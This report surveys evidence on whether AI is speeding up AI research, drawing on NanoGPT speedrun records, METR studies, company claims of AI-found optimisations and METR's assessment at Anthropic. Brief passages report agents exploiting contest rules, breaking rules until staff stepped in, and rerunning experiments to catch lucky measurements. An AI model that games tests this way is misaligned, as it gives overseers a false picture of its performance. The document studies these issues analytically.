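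*modded nanoGPT WR* (djdumpling, 2026) describes how three Yale students set a record in May 2026. They first tried cutting 30 of the 1,440 scheduled training steps, which saved 1.6 seconds but raised the loss to 3.283, just above the target. They then added a small correction to the model's attention layers, with its strength learned during training. The correction lowered the loss enough to make up for the missing steps and took about a second to compute, so the record fell by 0.6 seconds to 81.2 seconds. The students had tried a couple of dozen other ideas, most of which made things worse.

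### Imported, adapted and invented ideas

Between May 2024 and March 2026, 36 contributors set 77 records and cut the training time from 45 minutes to 1.43, a 31-fold speedup. METR used an AI coding tool to classify each record by where its main idea came from:

| Origin of the idea | Example | Speedup | Share of total (log scale) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imported from a paper or library | A faster attention library | 6.7x | about 55% |
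| Adapted from existing work | Skip connections borrowed from another type of network | 3.0x | about 30% |
| Invented in the contest | The Muon optimiser | 1.6x | about 15% |

Only one of the first 20 records came from an invention, the Muon optimiser, compared with a third of the later records. Large Chinese models such as Kimi K2 have since used Muon.

Much of the 31-fold speedup therefore came from competitors updating an old design, which is closer to catch-up progress than to discovery. Labour costs are further evidence of this. METR (2026) estimated that a 1% improvement cost about $200 of human work before record 19, in January 2025, and about $2,500 afterwards. The early records cost less because other researchers had already done most of the work.

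### Seven years of progress in 22 months

A 31-fold gain in 22 months is about 6.5x a year. But the starting point was essentially a 2019 design, so Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* spreads the gain over the seven years since GPT-2 and estimates that the number of operations needed fell by a factor of 1.61 a year. Whitfill's separate analysis gives a similar rate, and METR summarises the two as about 1.6x to 1.7x a year.

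Estimates of the total gain since GPT-2 look much further apart, at about 700x in one analysis and 75x in the other. They count different things:

| Estimate | What fell | Period | Total | Yearly factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gundlach | Operations, with the training text held constant | 2019–2026 | about 30x | 1.6x |
| Gundlach | Operations, including better data and better use of it | 2019–2026 | about 300x | 2.2x |
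| Whitfill | Training time on the same hardware | 2019–2026 | 707x | 2.6x |
| Gundlach | Cost in dollars, including cheaper chips | 2019–2024 | about 75x | 2.4x |
| Karpathy | Cost in dollars, including cheaper chips | 2019–2026 | 600x | 2.5x |

The 75x is roughly the ratio between the $43,000 to $50,000 cost of training the largest GPT-2 in 2019 and the $672 Karpathy spent to match it in 2024. Gundlach attributes about 10x of this to cheaper chips and 3x to fewer operations, which leaves a little over 2x for software that runs the same operations faster. The comparison ends before almost all of the speedrun's gains. Whitfill's 707x excludes cheaper chips but includes the speedrun and the faster software.

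The two analyses roughly agree when they cover the same things. For the smallest GPT-2, Gundlach's factors are 30x from the speedrun, 10x from data and a little over 2x from faster software, which multiply to about 700x. The match is partly luck, because Gundlach measured the software factor on a larger model and warns that some of his inputs could be wrong by a factor of four.

Willison (2026) quotes Karpathy's 600x figure for nanochat, the same figure that Byrnes broke down by cause. It includes the effect of cheaper chips, so the 2.5x a year it implies is not a rate of software progress alone. Many of nanochat's latest improvements came from the speedrun.

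Gundlach found that almost all the time saved within the speedrun between 2024 and 2026 came from fewer operations. Faster execution contributed only about 1.1x, so training time was a good stand-in for computation. His speedrun estimate of 1.61x a year is close to the 1.58x he derived from his earlier experiments at a constant scale. The two methods agree less well for the years they share, 2019 to 2023, when the experiments give a gain of 2.85x and the speedrun rate implies 6.77x. He suggests that some speedrun tricks work only on this benchmark, and that the experiments missed some innovations.

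### Seven series and one candidate date

In its August 2026 study *How much has discovery accelerated?*, METR looked directly for a speedup in contests and similar records. It plotted the history of seven optimisation problems and chose January 2026 as the date when AI's effect might have become visible.

| Series | What improves | History up to August 2026 | METR's reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| NanoGPT | Time to train a small language model | Regular records since September 2025 | Unclear |
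| CIFAR-10 | Time to train an image classifier to 94% accuracy on one chip | Latest accepted record cut 2.59 seconds by about 23% | Unclear |
| Hutter Prize | Compressed size of 1 GB of Wikipedia text | No new record since October 2023 | Too few records |
| Gurobi | Speed of a commercial solver | Yearly gains of 13%, 8.6%, 13.1% and 0.6% from 2022 to 2025 | No acceleration |
| MIPLIB | Best known solutions in a public problem library | Most active in late 2019 and early 2020 | No acceleration |
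| Stockfish | Strength of a chess program on fixed hardware | About 50 rating points a year since 2013 | No acceleration |
| Matrix-multiplication exponent | Proven limit on how fast the work grows with matrix size | From 2.3737 to 2.3713 since 2010 | No acceleration |

Gurobi and MIPLIB both concern mixed-integer programs, which are optimisation problems where some of the quantities must be whole numbers, as in scheduling.

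METR concluded that none of the seven series showed a clear change of slope. But it compared the plots by eye, without a statistical test. It also expects some errors in the data, because AI agents collected it. Three of the series could not have shown a change because they had no new entry after January 2026. The last Hutter record was in 2023, the last improvement to the exponent was in 2024, and the latest Gurobi release was in 2025.

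Of the remaining four, only NanoGPT and CIFAR-10 measure progress in training neural networks, and they are not independent. Jordan reports that the design of Muon, which helped speed up NanoGPT, came partly from experiments on CIFAR-10. The CIFAR-10 series also has little recent data. An AI system set its latest accepted record, and METR found that neither this record nor a later, unaccepted claim of 1.83 seconds was an unusually large improvement by historical standards.

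### The contrast with software vulnerabilities

METR applied the same approach to reports of security flaws in software, and there the change was obvious. The cURL project, which makes a widely used data-transfer tool, disclosed 9 vulnerabilities in all of 2025 and 36 by 24 June 2026. OpenSSL, an encryption library, disclosed 6 in 2025 and 39 by early August 2026. At a yearly rate, these are increases of about 8x and 11x. The increases were smaller but still clear for larger projects, at nearly 3x for the Firefox browser and about 2.5x for Microsoft.

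So plotting discoveries by date can reveal a break, at least a large one in a series with many entries. Microsoft issued more than 1,900 vulnerability reports in just over seven months, while the NanoGPT contest had produced about 80 records in two years. A doubling in the rate of discovery that would stand out in Microsoft's data could easily go unnoticed in a contest with so few records.

Money also affects the comparison, and METR lists it among several possible explanations. METR estimates that people had spent about 1,650 hours on the speedrun by April 2026, worth about $250,000. That month, Anthropic announced that it would donate up to $100 million worth of access to its Mythos Preview model for finding and fixing vulnerabilities. If companies spent that much on a training contest, its records might fall much faster too. METR's other possible explanations are that some problems are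 harder for AI, companies keep efficiency gains secret, and some of the data are poor.

The vulnerability data also show that official credit is a poor measure of AI's contribution. Only 1.3% of Microsoft's 2026 reports credit AI, although the company says AI is helping defenders find more flaws. The overall pace of a series is a better measure because it includes unrecorded help.

### The pace of the speedrun

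The official speedrun history credited AI agents with only five records by August 2026, but it shows several changes of pace:

| Period | Record at start | Record at end | Halvings per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 to January 2025 | 45 minutes | 2.9 minutes | about 6 |
| February to mid-July 2025 | 180 seconds | 178 seconds | almost none |
| Mid-July 2025 to March 2026 | 178 seconds | 86 seconds | about 1.5 |
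| March to October 2026 | 86 seconds | 6.7 seconds | about 6 |

The fast early progress was mostly catching up. Progress then nearly stopped, and one commenter in an online discussion recalled thinking that the contest had reached its limit. It resumed at a steady pace in the second half of 2025, starting in September according to METR. This pace, about 1.5 halvings a year, matches Ho and colleagues' central estimate for language models.

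METR thinks it conceivable that unattributed use of AI helped drive this revival. The May 2026 record is an example of such use. Official credit went to the students, but djdumpling writes that some of the ideas came from research sessions with Anthropic's Opus 4.7 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, as well as from published papers and another contest's leaderboard.

A simpler explanation for 2025, however, is that one hobbyist with free time can change the trend in a small contest. *How the NanoGPT speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months*, a post by one of the contributors, covers the first months of the revival. The contributor came up with most of the improvements, had been studying language models for only six months, and worked on the contest outside a regular job. METR found that 10 of the 38 contributors were responsible for 90% of the total speedup.

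If AI had been doing much of the contributors' work, each improvement should also have taken less human time. METR found that a 1% gain still took about 16 hours of work throughout the period when the record fell from 3 minutes to 1.5 minutes. Two leading contributors told METR that they had not become quicker at finding improvements with experience, because their tools and intuition got better but new ideas became scarcer.

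This is weak evidence against AI assistance. For most records, METR had an AI model estimate the hours from the published code, and the code does not show whether a person or a chatbot wrote it. The estimate also leaves out most of the thinking behind the records. One of the two contributors reported about 500 hours of background thinking and discussion over a year, equal to nearly a third of METR's total for everyone.

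### The jump in autumn 2026

METR published its study before the largest improvements in the contest's history. No record between January 2025 and April 2026 cut the time by more than 8%. Then one record cut it from 67.6 to 39.9 seconds by combining at least half a dozen changes. On 28 October, *N-gram hinted language modeling* (Brunborg, 2026) reported a run of 6.7 seconds.

Brunborg's method uses the computer's ordinary processors, which earlier competitors had left mostly idle while the H100 chips did the training. The processors build a table of short sequences of tokens and the tokens that most often follow each one in a large body of text. During training, the model receives the most common continuations as hints and learns how much weight to give them. The effect is largest on passages that recur only a few times, which are hard to learn from training alone. On several such passages,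 including one from *Moby-Dick*, the loss was 3.4 to 4.6 without hints and 0.03 to 0.19 with them. But most of the total gain comes from more ordinary text, such as birthday wishes and advertisements.

The speedrun record therefore no longer supports the conclusion that progress on NanoGPT is not accelerating. Between March and October 2026 the record time halved about 3.7 times, roughly the pace of the catching-up phase of 2024. But the last two records account for nine-tenths of those halvings. Without them, the time would have fallen only from 86 to 68 seconds, a slower pace than in the preceding eight months.

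A jump like this does not yet show a change in the trend, because competitors can put idle processors to work only once and later records will have to come from other improvements. Some of the gain also comes from using more text. Brunborg's table draws on 37 billion tokens, about 50 times as many as the record-holding model of early 2025 was trained on. Even if the gain is real for a model this small, it may not carry over to the far larger models that companies train.

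The jump also makes time a less reliable measure of computation. Gundlach had warned that start-up and data loading take up a larger share of the run as runs get shorter, and recommended counting operations and training tokens instead of time. A run of under seven seconds is an extreme case. Working out how much of Brunborg's sixfold gain is algorithmic efficiency, in the sense used for other estimates, would require a count of the operations on both kinds of processor.

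### Failed attempts and company secrets

The record list contains only successes. If AI tools let competitors test ten times as many ideas but most of them failed, the list would show only the few that worked. Records could also keep arriving at a steady rate while each one took more human effort, and the list would not show that either.

Contests also don't measure progress inside the leading companies, which have no reason to enter their best methods. METR considers it quite plausible that AI companies are finding undisclosed efficiency gains at a rising rate. Contestants using public models may also get less help from AI than the companies' own researchers do. Anthropic limited how well its public Fable 5 model assists with developing frontier language models, including building systems for the main stage of training. AI could therefore speed up research inside Anthropic more than it speeds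 up progress in a public contest on the same kind of work.

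## How much AI-found optimisations add to the yearly rate

Companies have announced efficiency gains that their AI systems found, and AI agents have set some of the records in public contests. To speed up software progress noticeably, these gains have to be large compared with the roughly 2.8x improvement that researchers were already making each year. Most of the documented gains equal between a few days and a few weeks of progress at that rate.

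### The value of a 1% gain

Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) introduced a system in which language models write candidate programs, automated tests score them, and the models then try to improve the best ones. The system found a better way to split up a large matrix multiplication that Gemini models rely on. This made the kernel, the small program that carries out the multiplication on a chip, 23% faster and cut Gemini's training time by 1%.

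The gain shrank because the kernel is only a small part of a training run. Running 1.23 times as fast cuts the kernel's own time by about 19%. If that saved 1% of the whole run, the kernel must have taken up about a twentieth of it, so even an infinitely fast kernel would have saved only about 5%.

To find what share of a year's progress a gain represents, divide the logarithm of the gain by the logarithm of the yearly factor. At 2.8x a year, AlphaEvolve's 1% cut in training time comes to 0.01005/1.03, or just under 1% of a year's progress, which is about three and a half days. Doubling the rate would take about a hundred such gains a year, or two a week, beyond what researchers would have found anyway. If each gain were 15%, it would take seven or eight a year.

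These conversions are uncertain because the 2.8x figure is. Across the range in the conference version of Ho and colleagues' study, a 1% gain equals one to ten days of progress. Estimates like theirs count operations, so a faster kernel would not appear in them.

AlphaEvolve also found a better rule for assigning jobs to machines in Google's data centres, which recovers 0.7% of the company's computing capacity. That gives Google more usable chips but doesn't make any training method more efficient.

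### Company claims since 2025

A year later, Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) listed new uses, including chip design and a database that writes 20% less redundant data, but gave no new figure for training Gemini. The largest training gains on the list came from customers. Schrödinger, a chemistry software company, made its models of the forces between atoms about four times as fast to train and run, but the 2.8x rate comes from a different kind of model. The payments company Klarna doubled the training speed of one of its biggest transformer models. That would be eight months of normal progress if Klarna had started from the best methods available, but it probably hadn't, since companies that specialise in training language models have put far more effort into their code.

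Meta reported larger gains on single kernels in *KernelEvolve* (2025). Its AI system made production kernels 1.5 to 2 times as fast and cut development time from weeks to hours. The effect on a whole workload depends on how much of its running time each kernel takes up. Doubling the speed of a kernel that takes up 5% of a training run would shorten the run by 2.5%, equivalent to nine days of algorithmic progress.

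OpenAI has published the largest figures for AI-found optimisations. Its *How GPT‑5.6 fuses frontier intelligence with frontier efficiency* (2026) credits the company's model GPT-5.6 Sol with two improvements in running finished models. Sol helped rewrite the kernels, which cut the cost of serving users by 20%. It also ran hundreds of experiments on a draft model, a small model that guesses several tokens ahead for the main model to check. This raised token-generation efficiency by more than 15%.

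Neither improvement makes training cheaper, so they should be compared with the fall in running costs. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that algorithmic progress cuts those costs by a factor of 3.2 a year. At that rate, the draft model equals about six weeks of progress and the kernels about ten. If the two gains don't overlap, together they make running the model about 1.44 times as efficient, which is nearly a third of a year's progress. OpenAI doesn't say how long the work took. If it took less than four months and engineers would have found none of these gains without Sol, running efficiency would have improved at more than twice the usual pace over that period.

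The second condition is doubtful because a draft model has to imitate a particular main model. Engineers therefore redo much of this work for every release, and the 3.2x already includes the gains from their earlier work. Even so, OpenAI's figures are the strongest public evidence that AI-found gains can be large compared with the trend.

OpenAI also announced that Sol had carried out the later stages of training for a smaller model, Luna, from a short prompt. According to an update to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol autonomously post-trained the smaller Luna model*, OpenAI employee Jason Liu explained that most of the configuration already existed from Sol's own training, and that Sol adapted it and ran the job. He thought this would otherwise have taken two researchers perhaps two extra weeks. Sol saved labour, but the announcement included no efficiency gain to compare with the trend.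 OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) places the whole GPT-5.6 family below the company's "High" threshold for AI self-improvement.

Fortune (2026) reports that Karpathy, working outside the large companies, let an agent run on a small language model for two days. It conducted 700 experiments and found 20 changes that helped. These changes sped up the training of a somewhat larger model by 11%, or about five weeks of normal progress. Karpathy had not found them himself, but many were adjustments to numerical settings. The model was small, so the gain may not carry over to a large training run.

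### Records credited to AI agents

By April 2026, the official history of the NanoGPT speedrun credited four records to AI agents, each alongside a human. METR rated the depth of every record, meaning how non-obvious its idea was, as shallow, moderate, deep or breakthrough.

| Agent | Developer | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Hiverge | Hiverge AI | Faster communication between chips, and an adjustment to connections that skip layers |
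| Locus | Intology | Two steps of the loss calculation merged into one kernel |
| Aster | Aster Lab | More efficient memory access in a kernel |
| Station | Dualverse AI | A higher minimum learning rate, and shorter text sequences early in training |

METR rated all four AI-found optimisations as shallow or moderate, and classed them as imports or adaptations of existing ideas. The Hiverge record saved about 1.2% and the Locus record about 0.9%, together worth about a week of normal progress. The Muon optimiser, a human invention, saved 21% in one step. But Station found that compiled code had been silently ignoring a setting, a bug that human competitors had missed for months.

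METR cautions against concluding that agents have shallower ideas than people, because a random sample of recent human records would look much the same. It is also unclear how closely people directed the agents, how much computation the agents used, and how many attempts failed.

Later results are larger. BestHub's *Recursive AI Takes Its First Step* reports that an automated research system from Recursive beat a NanoGPT record of 79.7 seconds. In another contest, with a fixed training budget, the same system made an improvement equivalent to cutting training time by a factor of 1.3, or three months of normal progress. It did this by giving the model a memory for sequences of two and three tokens, similar to a design published by DeepSeek.

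Hiverge's system set the latest accepted record in the CIFAR-10 contest. It cut the record time by about 23%, which equals three to six months of progress at the rates earlier studies found for image classifiers. A later, unaccepted claim of 1.83 seconds came from an attempt with Anthropic's Fable model, and METR notes signs that the attempt exploited the rules.

Prime Intellect, an AI company, ran agents on a separate NanoGPT track where competitors may change only the optimiser and related settings, and try to reach a target in the fewest training steps. Its *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Opus 4.7 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made about 10,000 training runs in two weeks. Opus reached the target in 2,930 steps, compared with a human record of 2,990. This 2% reduction equals a week of normal progress, assuming each step takes the same amount of computation.

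The agents were good at tuning and combining published methods. When Prime Intellect required each idea to be new, neither agent improved on the baseline. Staff also stepped in about 100 times, mostly to check on the agents but sometimes to restart them or correct rule-breaking.

| Gain found by AI | What improved | Normal progress |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaEvolve, 1% | Gemini training time | 3½ days |
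| Hiverge, 1.2% | NanoGPT training time | 4 days |
| Opus 4.7, 2% | Steps on the optimiser track | 7 days |
| Karpathy's agent, 11% | Training time of a small model | 5 weeks |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, over 15% | Token generation | 6 weeks |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, 20% | Cost of serving users | 10 weeks |
| Recursive, 1.3x | Training time in a fixed-budget contest | 3 months |

### The expenditure horizon

Records don't show how much a gain cost or how much further an agent could go. In July 2026, METR proposed a measure that accounts for cost, the expenditure horizon, which is the budget at which an agent and a human would achieve the same improvement. The agent would achieve more than the human on a smaller budget and less on a larger one.

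For human work, METR used its figure of about $2,500 per 1% improvement on the NanoGPT speedrun, which assumes 16 hours at $150 an hour. Two leading contributors described six of their records, which took about 142 hours and improved the time by 9.8% in total, or roughly 14 hours per 1%. The AI model's estimates from published code gave about 16 hours of work per 1%, after METR corrected for the model's tendency to guess too low.

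It then ran six models as agents, starting from the March 2026 record of 85.56 seconds. The six included OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5, and Anthropic's Opus 4.1 and Opus 4.8. Each agent had 32 H100 chips and could spend up to $10,000 over five days. In most runs, 70% to 90% of the money went on experiments and the rest on running the model.

Training times vary from run to run, so an agent that tries many versions will eventually get a lucky result. METR therefore retested each claimed improvement by running it more than 40 times. The apparent progress of GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 disappeared, leaving both with a horizon of $0. The other four models had horizons between $600 and $3,300. Opus 4.8 did best, with a real gain of about 1.5%. GPT-5.5 came second, with a gain of about 1% and a horizon of $2,300.

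Anthropic describes the same problem in its system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a model from April 2026. After finishing an optimisation task, Mythos ran about 160 more experiments. Most were reruns of identical code, and its notes on one result read "Pure grind — same code, lucky measurement".

The speedrun's maintainer reviewed the changes made by Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, and judged that about 60% of Opus's speedup and 50% of GPT-5.5's came from changes good enough to accept. On these estimates, the acceptable gains were about 0.9% for Opus and 0.5% for GPT-5.5, or three days and two days of normal progress. The best changes included a faster way of loading training text, which GPT-5.5 found by studying its own timing logs. Others would have broken easily, such as freezing part of the network once the loss came within about 0.001 of the target. The maintainer described most of the work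 as "fiddling with knobs" that would be less useful for other models.

The dollar figures depend heavily on the assumed cost of human work. At $1,000 for each 1%, Opus 4.8's horizon falls to $120, and at $10,000 it rises to $14,400. The speedup of about 1.5% does not change, and is more useful for judging the effect on a trend. METR also thinks its set-up wasted money on experiments, though it doubts that a cheaper one would have produced a much larger speedup.

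The test could understate AI's value for two other reasons. The starting record included work by agents, so some of the easiest gains had already been made. METR also measured agents working alone, and a person using an agent may do better than either would separately.

### Why agents run out of gains

If an agent can do $3,300 worth of human work, running it ten times might seem to give $33,000 worth. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&amp;D*, explain why it doesn't. They compare possible improvements to apples on a tree. People can eventually reach all of them, but a robot can reach only the lower ones, although it picks those faster and more cheaply. Their formula for the share of apples left on the tree is:

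remaining = λ × e^(−r_H x_H − r_A x_A) + (1 − λ) × e^(−r_H x_H)

λ is the share of apples within the robot's reach. x_H and x_A are the amounts spent on people and on agents, and r_H and r_A are the rates at which each finds apples for a given amount of money. The first term covers the low apples, which both can pick, and the second covers the high ones, which only people can.

Suppose a tree has 100 apples, the agent can reach 30, and each dollar spent on the agent finds apples within its reach ten times as fast as a dollar spent on people. With r_A at 1 and r_H at 0.1, the formula gives these harvests for either one working alone:

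| Units of money spent | Apples picked by agent | Apples picked by people |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19 | 10 |
| 2 | 26 | 18 |
| 3.4 | 29 | 29 |
| 6.8 | 30 | 49 |

The expenditure horizon is 3.4 units. Spending another 3.4 units gets one more apple from the agent or 20 from people. A company should return to human work before the horizon, once the next dollar buys more from a person than from the agent, which in this example happens after about 1.35 units.

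Under this model, better agents therefore produce a jump in the level of progress rather than a break in the trend. A new agent finds the optimisations within its reach, and then people go back to finding the same fraction of what remains each year, from a smaller pool. If a stronger agent arrives every few months, the jumps could look like a faster trend, but only for as long as each agent can find optimisations that the last one couldn't.

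Cunningham and Shetty also work out when such a process would sustain itself. Suppose the apples are improvements to AI, so harvesting them makes the next robot taller. Progress then continues without people if the apples just above the robot's reach are dense enough that each gain in height leads to a larger one. They offer this as a proof of concept and don't estimate whether AI research meets the condition.

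Much of the difference between headline results comes from how far people had already optimised the code. In an Anthropic internal test of speeding up the training of a small language model, Opus 4.6 averaged a 34x speedup, where a skilled person would take four to eight hours to reach 4x. On the speedrun, which people had already spent well over a thousand hours optimising, the newer Opus 4.8 improved the time by 1.5%.

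In practice, human discoveries can open up new improvements for agents to find, and agents help people as well as working alone. The model leaves out both effects. METR's spending curves also flattened less sharply than the apple analogy suggests. For GPT-5.2, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8, each doubling of spending added roughly the same gain, even into the thousands of dollars.

### Stronger agents since METR's test

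METR's six models did not include Fable 5, Opus 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* tested these and others in 153 runs on the optimiser track. The agents had no internet access and started from a recipe that needed 3,290 steps, while the best human claim stood at 2,600. The table gives the steps that each model's best run needed:

| Model | After 24 hours | Best result | Share of gap to human record closed |
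|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 3,010 | 2,726 | 82% |
| Opus 5 | 3,045 | 2,920 | 54% |
| Opus 4.8 | 3,180 | 3,018 | 39% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3,160 | 3,042 | 36% |
| GPT-5.5 | 3,234 | 3,234 | 8% |

Fable 5 saved 280 steps in its first day, five times as many as GPT-5.5. It saved another 284 over the next week or so, which means its progress had slowed but not stopped. The weaker models often dropped an idea after one bad result, while the stronger ones retested borderline ideas and retried failed ones when the rest of the recipe changed.

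No run produced a fundamentally new method, and nearly all the models found similar ideas. People had already made the same kind of progress, so the results show how quickly agents can reproduce known progress rather than extend it. Some of the gap between models may be due to luck, because Prime Intellect usually started at least three runs per model and continued the most promising. Still, a horizon measured for Opus 4.8 in July is probably too low for the best agents available by August.

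### Many announcements and few signs in the trend

METR called it "somewhat of a puzzle" that public optimisation records were not improving any faster by August 2026 despite so many announced discoveries. The small size of most gains explains much of this. A 1% improvement is hard to see in a contest where human records often save 1% to 3%, and it would not show up at all in estimates of software progress for language models, because their error bars are too wide.

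Overlap with human work reduces the effect further. Google DeepMind says AlphaEvolve cut kernel optimisation from weeks of expert effort to days of automated experiments, which implies that experts could have found similar gains a few weeks later. Cunningham and Shetty cite another AI system that sped up a kernel in the protein-structure model AlphaFold by more than 15%. The engineers who set the task said the system's strategy resembled the best human solutions but was better executed. If people would soon have found the same optimisation, the lasting benefit is the time they can spend on other work.

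People rarely announce failures, so announcements make AI look more productive than it is. Karpathy's agent ran 700 experiments, and only 20 led to a change he kept. This selective reporting helps explain why the announcements seem out of proportion to the trend, but it cannot hide an acceleration in the trend.

Delay could hide some of the gains from AI-found optimisations, at least inside companies. Google had used its scheduling rule for more than a year before the public heard of it in May 2025, and gains from models released in mid-2026 may not yet have reached a finished training run. Delay is less likely to hide gains in the contests, where competitors can publish a record as soon as they have checked it.

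Secrecy leaves the most room for a large hidden effect. To double the rate of progress, a company would need to find an extra 9% gain in training efficiency every month, and the gains would have to add up and still work at full scale. Outsiders might not notice, but the company's own staff should. When Anthropic's staff began using Mythos Preview, several reported that it had independently made a major research contribution. Anthropic followed up each claim and found the contribution was real but "smaller or differently shaped" than people had first thought. In some cases Mythos had reliably carried out a plan that a person had specified. Anthropic checked only positive claims, so it could have missed contributions that nobody reported. It published these findings in April 2026, before Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol came out.

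## Evidence from inside one company: METR at Anthropic

A company's staff can see efficiency gains that never reach a contest or a published model. In autumn 2026 Anthropic let METR study part of its internal record of such gains. METR concluded that the company was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before October 2025, and that AI was responsible for most of the current speed-up. But Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can check only part of the argument.

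### What METR saw and what it could publish

The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. They held about 15 interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, training computation, headcount and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). According to a passage quoted in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026; RSI is recursive self-improvement, or AI that builds better AI), METR also saw separate metrics for the main training stage and for reinforcement learning, scores for unreleased models, Anthropic's own analyses of how much AI speeds up its work, and forecasts for a future model.

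Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR had limited access to Anthropic's internal systems and unreleased models, so it depended on data the company supplied. Halfway through METR's work, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divides its computation between safety work and making models more capable.

METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models, mostly for data analysis. One team member had discussed a job with Anthropic and turned down an offer, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work. METR also acknowledged that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticised the redactions. Its staff do not seem to have expected a large effect. Mowshowitz reports that the result surprised them, and that the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15x to 1.3x in 2026.

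METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had removed material and whether METR's findings depended on that material. It used that right to publish a table of evidence it had seen but could not describe. The table lists key intermediate measures, details of bottlenecks and forecasts, and estimates of algorithmic progress. METR therefore saw, but could not publish, direct estimates of software progress inside a leading AI company, which every outside study has to infer.

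The missing material would probably not have settled the question. METR writes that much of it had several plausible interpretations, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's were very unsure how to put it together. Still, readers have to rely on METR's judgement more than METR considers ideal.

### AECI and the slope ratio

The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, known as AECI, which Anthropic introduced in its risk evaluations for Claude Mythos Preview. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a page of notes on the method, explains that Anthropic builds AECI the same way as the public index but adds internal benchmarks. Anthropic can score an unreleased model from any subset of the tests, but outsiders cannot rerun the calculation.

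METR found that Anthropic's scores rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR's chart shows scores rising by about 29 points a year after that date, which implies about 15 a year before it. In the year to October 2026, Anthropic made almost as much progress as it would have made in two years at the old rate.

| Analysis | Slope ratio |
|---|---|
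| AECI, Anthropic's models | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| AECI, other choices of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| AECI, models from all developers | 1.4 |
| METR's overall judgement | about 2 (1.3 or 3 would not surprise METR) |

On its own, the confidence interval makes the result look more certain than it is, because it covers only the noise within one way of doing the analysis. When METR makes other reasonable choices, the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9, and the low end is close to no acceleration.

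The drop to 1.4 matters most, because it means that most of the acceleration disappeared when METR included every developer's models. METR gave two possible explanations and did not choose between them. Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, which would make the later rise look steeper than it was. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do, in which case including the rivals' models would obscure a real change.

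AECI may also spread the strongest models further apart than the public index does. OpenAI's o1 model, from December 2024, scores 142.5 on AECI and 142.7 on the public ECI. For o3, released four months later, AECI is about 2 points higher. Claude Fable 5.2 scores 179.4 on AECI, against 173 on the public index in early December. From o3 to Fable 5.2, AECI rose about a sixth more than the public index did. If none of that gap existed before October 2025, the same models would give a slope ratio nearer 1.6 on the public scale. This is a rough correction based on a handful of models, and the gap could also mean that Anthropic's internal tests measure abilities that public ones miss.

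METR's overall judgement covers only capabilities on well-specified tasks, where a grader can tell whether the answer is right, and METR considers the link to wider usefulness uncertain. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026), which carried the Associated Press account, reported more broadly that the company was developing its systems about twice as quickly as a year earlier. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) attributes the judgement to most, but not all, of the METR staff who worked on the assessment.

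### Readings from earlier in 2026

Anthropic had published its own estimates before METR's assessment, and they varied. Mythos Preview was well above the earlier AECI trend of 13.6 points a year, and represented about six months of progress in two months. Anthropic then released Claude Opus 4.7, which was back on the trend. At that point it was reasonable to conclude that Mythos was a one-off, since it belonged to a new, larger class of model than the Opus family.

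| Date in 2026 | Source | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| April | AECI score of Mythos Preview | Six months of progress in two |
| August | Anthropic's risk report, public version | Significantly faster, but less than 2x |
| August | Same report, private version | Just under 2x, possibly more |
| September | Opus 5.5 system card | At least 1.5x |
| By early November | System card for a Haiku model | About 1.7x |
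| November | METR's assessment | 1.9x on AECI |

The two August entries come from the same document. The public version of the risk report said that AI was making Anthropic's research significantly faster "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version, which METR read, gave a central estimate just below two and said it was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a 1.97x speed-up. According to Brinsa, METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

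The wording mattered because a doubling is also the threshold in Anthropic's safety policy. In a companion document, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the July models posed little catastrophic risk, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

The estimates that rise from 1.5x to 1.7x to 1.9x share most of their data, and each adds only a few recent models, so they are not independent measurements. Mowshowitz attributes the last step, from 1.7x to 1.9x, to the unreleased models that METR could include. A slope ratio also tends to climb for a while after a real break, because the later segment starts with very few points and gains more gradually.

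Scores published since the assessment have stayed close to the steeper line. On 4 December Anthropic disclosed an internal model with an AECI of 186.3. *Seth Lifland's Shortform* (Lifland, 2026) compares this with Fable 5.2's 179.4. The 6.9-point gap is about three months of progress at the new rate and more than five at the old one. The new rate fits better, because commenters on the post put Anthropic's public models two or three months behind its internal ones and Fable 5.2 was already almost a month old. One commenter calculated that Anthropic's best internal score rose 4.5 points between September and November, or about 27 points a year.

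That continues the trend without accelerating it further. If AI-driven research were strongly speeding itself up, the slope should keep getting steeper, but two months is far too short to show that.

### Why METR credits AI

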